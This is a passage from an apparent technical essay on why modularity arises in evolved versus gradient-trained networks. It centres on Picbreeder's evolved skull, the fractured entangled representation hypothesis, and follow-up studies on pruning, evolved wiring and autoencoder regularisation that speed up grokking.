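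Modularity may also arise without a changing goal. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, 2010) proposes that it arises when the same genes have to produce a new pattern of activity and keep their old ones, because separate groups of genes reduce the conflict between the patterns. A language model that must handle both French and computer code with one set of weights faces a similar demand. But such a demand is not always enough, as the weak specialisation in Béna and Goodman's divided networks showed.

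Much of the modularity of bodies may also have physical causes that networks lack. Cells that digest food need to be close to the food, and muscle cells have to line up for their forces to combine, but distance doesn't matter in a fully connected layer. Different functions can also require different chemistry. A cell in the stomach lining needs a steady concentration of potassium to make acid, whereas a nerve cell moves potassium across its membrane to send signals, so one cell could hardly do both jobs well.

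A more recent comparison, called selection for selectability, is about which changes are easy to make. In biology, the usual equation is

Δz = Gβ

Here z is a list of average traits in a population, β measures how strongly selection favours an increase in each trait, and G measures how much each trait varies and how much the traits vary together. Suppose height and weight each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. If selection favours only height, with a strength of 1, height rises by 1 and weight rises by 0.8, even though selection did not favour weight.

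For a small step of gradient descent, the change in a network's outputs has the same form:

Δf = −ηKg

The list f contains the outputs, g measures how the loss changes with each output, and K measures how much the same weights affect different outputs. Training one behaviour can therefore change another unintentionally. According to this account, evolution gradually reshapes G so that common mutations produce combinations of traits that the environment repeatedly favours. Training similarly reshapes K so that small weight changes produce useful combinations of behaviour.

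Critics of the biological half of this argument doubt that selection often favours genes for making later adaptation easier. A gene usually spreads because it helps the organism now, and any benefit to evolvability is a side effect. The shared form of the equations is also weak evidence of a shared process, because many systems respond to a small push in proportion to its strength. The account would be more convincing if researchers measured K during training and found that it came to match demands that recur in the data.

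### What each account predicts inside a network

These accounts lead to different predictions, which researchers can test by examining copies of a network saved at different stages of training or by changing how they train it.

| Account | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Tinkering | New abilities attached to older mechanisms, with some leftovers and many parts that serve several purposes |
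| Stable subassemblies | Parts that already work by themselves before the network combines them |
| Varying goals | Groups that match recurring subtasks, and clearer groups when training alternates between related goals |
| Connection costs | Weak separation in ordinary networks and stronger separation under a penalty, even on tasks that don't divide |
| Selectability | Behaviours that change together in fine-tuning because training repeatedly required the combination |
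| Gradient descent with no pressure except the loss | Mechanisms spread over many connections, with details that depend on the random starting weights |

Several of these predictions could hold in the same network, since a new skill might build on an old mechanism that training has spread over thousands of connections. The prediction about connection costs is the easiest to test, because engineers can switch a penalty on connections on or off. Results so far partly support it. Gao and colleagues obtained much smaller circuits by forcing most weights to zero, but small circuits do not necessarily form separate groups.

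Tinkering is harder to test, because it concerns how a network reached its present state. Two networks that learned different tasks will differ inside for that reason alone, so a fairer test would compare networks that produce the same output but have different training histories.

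## One image, two training histories

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. People bred the first over many generations on a website called Picbreeder. The researchers then trained the second by gradient descent to copy the first network's picture. The copy looks identical, but the second network draws it very differently.

### Networks that draw pictures

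Both networks are compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), which compute a pixel's colour from its position. The inputs are the pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates, x and y, its distance from the centre of the picture, and a constant. The outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running either network once for every pixel produces the whole picture.

The neurons in Picbreeder's networks use a mixture of functions. A sine function makes it easy to draw a repeating pattern, and a Gaussian function makes it easy to draw a symmetric one:

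Gaussian(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

This gives about 0.56 both when x is 0.5 and when x is −0.5, because squaring removes the sign. A neuron that computes it therefore has the same activation at mirrored points on the left and right of the picture. The same is true of any later neuron that depends on x only through this one, so a single early neuron can make the whole picture symmetric.

CPPNs are unusually easy to inspect. A CPPN that draws a 256 by 256 pixel image has only 65,536 inputs, one per pixel, whereas nobody can record how a language model's neuron responds to every possible text. Researchers can show a neuron's response to every input in one picture by colouring each pixel according to the neuron's activation there. The final image likewise shows the network's output for every input, while a picture from an ordinary image generator is only one of countless possible outputs.

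### Breeding a skull

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, let people breed pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own network, and picked one or more as parents. The site combined the parents if there were several, made random changes and showed the next generation. Users could publish pictures they liked for others to breed further. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a surviving record of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.

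The site used an algorithm called NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), which changes a network's structure as well as its weights. NEAT starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection, so new parts can build on patterns the network already produces.

In the skull's ancestry, left-right symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36, long before anything looked like a skull. A pattern resembling a face, with eyes and a mouth, also came before the skull. Users had no fixed target and could follow whatever looked promising, so someone who started with an image of an egg might end up with a teapot.

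### Copying it with gradient descent

The evolved network has irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. When Kumar and colleagues kept this wiring, randomised the weights and trained the network by gradient descent to draw the skull, all three attempts got stuck. They therefore converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that performs exactly the same calculation. Where a connection had skipped layers, they added neurons that pass the value along unchanged.

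They then gave the layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel. They call this SGD, although each step used all the pixels rather than a random batch.

Because of the conversion, the evolved mechanism is one possible setting of the weights that gradient descent adjusted. So if training produced a messier mechanism, it wasn't because the architecture couldn't represent a tidy one.

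### Inside the two networks

The evolved network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and its other neurons repeat them. Symmetry emerges early and lasts through the later layers. Some neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network is a patchwork of many more patterns, some full of fine detail that looks nothing like a skull. It does not represent the two sides as symmetric in any of the 12 layers before the output.

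The number of patterns exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The conversion placed a small network inside a larger one and filled the spare neurons with copies, whereas gradient descent started with random weights everywhere and with no pressure to leave neurons unused. The late symmetry is better evidence of a difference, because a network can use all its neurons and still be symmetric throughout.

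The researchers also ran weight sweeps, in which they varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changes how wide the skull's mouth opens, and another makes it wink. In the trained network, sweeps distort the picture and usually break its symmetry. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained one, weights that change the size of the fruit also change the stem, and the stem's colour changes with the background.

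The patterns and the sweeps partly overlap as evidence. If every neuron in a layer is symmetric, changing a later weight can't make the picture asymmetric, so symmetric patterns guarantee symmetric sweeps. But they don't guarantee separate control of the mouth or the stem, and this separate control is the better evidence that the evolved networks are modular.

The trained network might also be orderly in a way that single neurons don't reveal. The team checked for this with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in a layer. These combinations looked slightly more organised than the single neurons, but much less so than the evolved network. The team then changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't favour single neurons over combinations of them. The evolved network's output still changed in meaningful ways, and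 the trained network's output was still distorted.

Simple algebra supports the claim about symmetry. A weighted sum of symmetric patterns is symmetric, so if a layer's neurons are asymmetric, no other choice of directions can make the whole layer symmetric. Another choice might still separate symmetric patterns from asymmetric ones.

Networks that used only ReLU also developed asymmetric, finely detailed patterns that cancelled out before the output, so mixing functions isn't the cause of the disorder either.

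### The hypothesis and its limits

From these comparisons and some evidence of patchwork in language models, Kumar and colleagues propose the fractured entangled representation (FER) hypothesis. It holds that when deep learning models are trained to achieve a specific objective, typically with gradient descent, their representations tend to have two faults:

- They are fractured, which means that the information behind a single concept is in disconnected pieces. Different pieces do the same job in different contexts, where one would have been enough.
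- They are entangled, which means that behaviours that ought to be independent affect one another. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

The opposite is an ideal called a unified factored representation (UFR), which has one unbroken function for each key capability and keeps independent capabilities separate. The researchers don't assume that any network can fully achieve it.

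Two ways of drawing a pair of eyes show what fracture means. Let e be a pattern that is 1 at both eyes and 0 elsewhere, and let l and r be patterns that are 1 only at the left or the right eye. A network could set the brightness in either of these ways:

unified: brightness = w × e

fractured: brightness = u × l + v × r

If w, u and v are all 1, the pictures are identical. Raising w to 1.5 brightens both eyes, while raising u to 1.5 brightens only the left one. If the neuron for the left eye also darkened the jaw, and another neuron cancelled the darkening, the network would be entangled too, because changing the eye would also change the jaw.

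A network can therefore behave perfectly and still have either fault. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the hypothesis in causal terms, as a gap between representations that match in everything an observer sees but differ when someone intervenes. The same gap made it hard to identify circuits from behaviour alone.

UFR also differs from a short description. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed network for drawing a skull might have no separate control for the jaw, since one still picture doesn't show that jaws move. Searching for the smallest mechanism could therefore lead away from a modular one.

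The hypothesis is about "conventional SGD", by which the researchers mean gradient descent on a fixed architecture towards a single target. They think other uses of gradient descent might cause much less FER. They also expect evolution to produce FER, especially when it aims at one fixed objective. The hypothesis is therefore narrower than a general claim that evolution produces tidier networks than gradient descent.

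### Four differences between the networks

The two skulls have different histories in at least four respects, so the comparison can't show which of them made the evolved network orderly.

| Difference | Evolved skull | Trained skull | How to test it separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search method | Random changes followed by selection | Gradient descent | Use gradient descent without a fixed target |
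| Goal | Whatever users found interesting | The skull from the first step | Evolve networks towards the skull |
| Growth | A small network that gained parts | Full size throughout | Let a network grow during gradient descent |
| Judge | People | A measure of error | Replace the people |

Kumar and colleagues cite some evidence about the effect of the goal. In a 2011 study, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks towards existing Picbreeder pictures, and the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. Starting with small networks and growing them through random changes is therefore not enough to produce Picbreeder's compact designs. But the study removed the human judges as well as the open-ended search, and a large network isn't necessarily fractured.

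Earle and colleagues tested the role of people by rebuilding Picbreeder with AI agents as its users. The agents, vision-language models that interpret both pictures and text, had no target. They chose among 15 pictures at a time and continued for 20 generations before publishing. According to Sakana AI's summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a skull that the agents evolved changed more smoothly under disturbance than one made by gradient descent, but it was less cleanly separated into parts than the skull that people had evolved.

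This suggests that open-ended evolution can produce some of the order without people making the choices. Human taste still has some influence, because vision-language models learn from pictures and text that people made. The comparison is also based only on single examples of a skull.

The agents took smaller detours than people did. One human lineage reached a car by way of a face, an eye and a frog. One of the agents' lineages went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. If large detours help produce general-purpose parts, this difference could explain why the agents' skull was less orderly, but nobody has tested that.

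People may also have favoured orderly networks without looking inside them. Kumar and colleagues note that people tend to find symmetry beautiful, so users would often have kept symmetric pictures. And because users chose among pictures drawn by randomly altered networks, a network whose altered versions often drew good-looking pictures was likely to have more descendants.

A weight sweep changes a network in much the same way. Picbreeder's networks had gone through something like this test for many generations, while the loss used in gradient descent never rewarded passing it. This doesn't invalidate the sweeps, because a network that changes gracefully is useful for further learning. But it could explain the result without relying on the particular steps that led to the skull.

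### How much three pictures can show

The detailed comparison covers three pictures out of thousands, and the researchers chose which sweeps to print. They say they tried to choose representative examples that showed both kinds of network at their best, and they published every sweep for the three pictures. They also cite a systematic study by Huizinga and colleagues (2018), which found that separate controls for meaningful features were common in Picbreeder's networks, so the three orderly evolved networks are unlikely to be rare exceptions.

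A harder problem is that people judged by eye which patterns and changes were orderly. Human users had selected the evolved pictures because they looked appealing, so a human judge may be biased towards the networks that produced them. This matters little for symmetry, which anyone can measure by comparing the two halves of a pattern, but it matters more for judging whether a change is "meaningful".

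The argument is weakest where it extends from the skull network to language models. Kumar and colleagues defend the analogy by arguing that a CPPN's picture is everything the network can do, as is the full range of a language model's answers. But the skull network trained on every pixel it would ever have to draw, so it had nothing left to generalise to, and using separate mechanisms for the two sides did not raise its loss once both were accurate. A language model constantly has to process new text, so reusing mechanisms can lower its loss.

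Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might unify a network's mechanisms. They propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight and eventually many more, to see whether it comes to represent what skulls have in common. Until someone runs this experiment, the skull example shows only that conventional training can fail to find a tidy mechanism that the architecture allows, not how often this happens in large models.

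### What the wiring contributes

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether the evolved wiring helps gradient descent. They took evolved networks in their layered form, kept the weights of 0 and 1 that encode the wiring, and randomised the rest. With suitable settings, training then produced partly orderly patterns, many of them symmetric, but it never recovered the original mechanism. Some of the order therefore seems to come from the evolved wiring, even when gradient descent learns the remaining weights from scratch.

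They also found a way to improve networks that had no evolved wiring. After ordinary training, they looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer with very similar patterns, deleted one of each pair and retrained the network. Repeating this reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights didn't have this effect, so which connections remained mattered more than how many.

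To measure order without relying on human judges, they changed each nonzero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object:

score = weights that pass ÷ all nonzero weights

Networks pruned by the standard methods scored zero on all three Picbreeder pictures, while the new method always scored above zero. Scores also rose when the researchers used a variant of gradient descent that reached a lower loss, so some of the disorder may come from incomplete optimisation.

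The score detects fragility better than it detects modularity. A weight would pass if it had no effect on the picture or slightly blurred every feature at once, though neither kind of weight would let anyone control the mouth separately.

The best number of layers differed from picture to picture. When Do and colleagues added or removed up to three layers, the score peaked at one depth and fell quickly on either side. They attribute this to the share of compositional settings among the weight settings that draw the picture well. Their theory counts a setting as compositional only if each neuron has few nonzero input weights. But in a dense network, settings with weights of exactly zero take up no volume, much as a line takes up no area. The share is therefore zero at every depth and can't explain why one depth is best.

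They also trained a single network to draw three different targets and pruned it in the same way, and the orderly patterns disappeared. This suggests that more data doesn't automatically produce unity. But it isn't a direct test of the proposal to train a network on many skulls, because different objects have much less in common than different skulls do.

### Pressure towards regular patterns

Sheppard and colleagues kept the fixed architecture and the single target but added a second demand to the loss. Alongside the main network, they trained a small autoencoder to compress the main network's activity and rebuild it. The main network then had to minimise

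total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the new demand. In one version, the autoencoder had to squeeze a neuron's activations on all 65,536 pixels through just two numbers. A symmetric or repetitive pattern is easier to rebuild from so little information than an irregular one, so the main network had a reason to make its patterns regular.

If the autoencoder adapted to all irregular patterns, it would gradually stop discouraging them. To prevent this, the team updated it only on the activations it already rebuilt best. They also rescaled each neuron's activations so that the main network couldn't reduce the error just by shrinking them. They call the autoencoder a unified factored organizer.

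In the best examples, networks trained this way to draw the Picbreeder butterfly had more symmetric patterns, and some neurons represented its main features. The results varied with the random starting weights, and both networks shown drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. One also had many near-copies of the same regular pattern. A unified representation shouldn't need such copies, so regular patterns alone don't establish UFR. Weight sweeps would better test whether these networks also have separate controls for separate features.

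The clearest numbers come from experiments on grokking. The team trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97 and counted the steps until a network solved at least 99 per cent of the other half. They ran each version eight times.

| Training | Median steps to grok | Runs that grokked | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay alone | 98,000 | 8 of 8 | |
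| Weight decay and the fastest autoencoder | 8,000 | 8 of 8 | 12 times |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 | |
| Fastest autoencoder alone | 11,000 | 6 of 8 | 114 times |
| A more reliable autoencoder alone | 16,000 | 8 of 8 | 78 times |

The 114-fold speed-up is therefore real, but it came with a risk of not grokking within four million steps. The smaller, 12-fold speed-up is relative to one strength of weight decay, and a different strength might have narrowed the gap. Both speed-ups are also measured in steps rather than computing time, and training the autoencoder takes extra computation.

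Any tight limit on the network's activity may produce part of the gain. In one version, an autoencoder with fixed random weights made grokking about three times as fast as with weight decay alone. In another, it stopped seven of eight runs from grokking in the time allowed. Trained autoencoders did better than random ones in every matched comparison, so learning which patterns to encourage seems to help.

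The fastest versions in the grokking experiments regularised attention, whereas the butterfly experiments regularised neurons. The grokking results show that pressure towards regularity can help a network reach a general solution sooner, but they don't directly measure whether its mechanisms are unified or separate.

### Whether history or pressure matters

Kumar and colleagues argue that the evolved skull is orderly because symmetry came first and everything added later inherited it. A network that learns the two sides separately has to merge them afterwards, which may be much harder. They suggest that language models face a similar problem when they learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time, because calculus requires arithmetic and the models don't yet have a reliable general mechanism for arithmetic.

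The butterfly experiments by Sheppard and colleagues count against the strongest version of this view. Their networks started at full size with random weights and were trained toward one picture from the beginning, yet some developed much more regular patterns. Regularity therefore doesn't require a long, wandering history if training rewards regularity directly, though the separate controls found in the evolved skull may still require one.

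Do and colleagues provide some evidence for the history explanation, since wiring inherited from evolution helped even without a reward for regular patterns. The two explanations also overlap, because Picbreeder's users put pressure on networks by choosing which ones had descendants, and the effects of those choices accumulated in the wiring and weights.

These follow-ups are only partly independent of the original work. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who co-wrote the original paper, also worked on the autoencoder study, and their co-author Akarsh Kumar worked on the AI version of Picbreeder. Stanley had also helped create Picbreeder. Do and colleagues, a separate group, also found that ordinary training produced disorderly networks.

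To test directly whether history matters, researchers could use gradient descent to train one network on the skull's ancestors in order, from the first symmetric patterns to the face and finally the skull, without any reward for regularity. They could train a second network with the same layers on the skull alone, with the autoencoder's pressure throughout. They would then sweep the weights to measure how well each network can change the mouth without disturbing the eyes. If only the first network can do this, the order of learning matters in a way that the added pressure doesn't replace. If only the second can, the pressure matters more than the order of learning.
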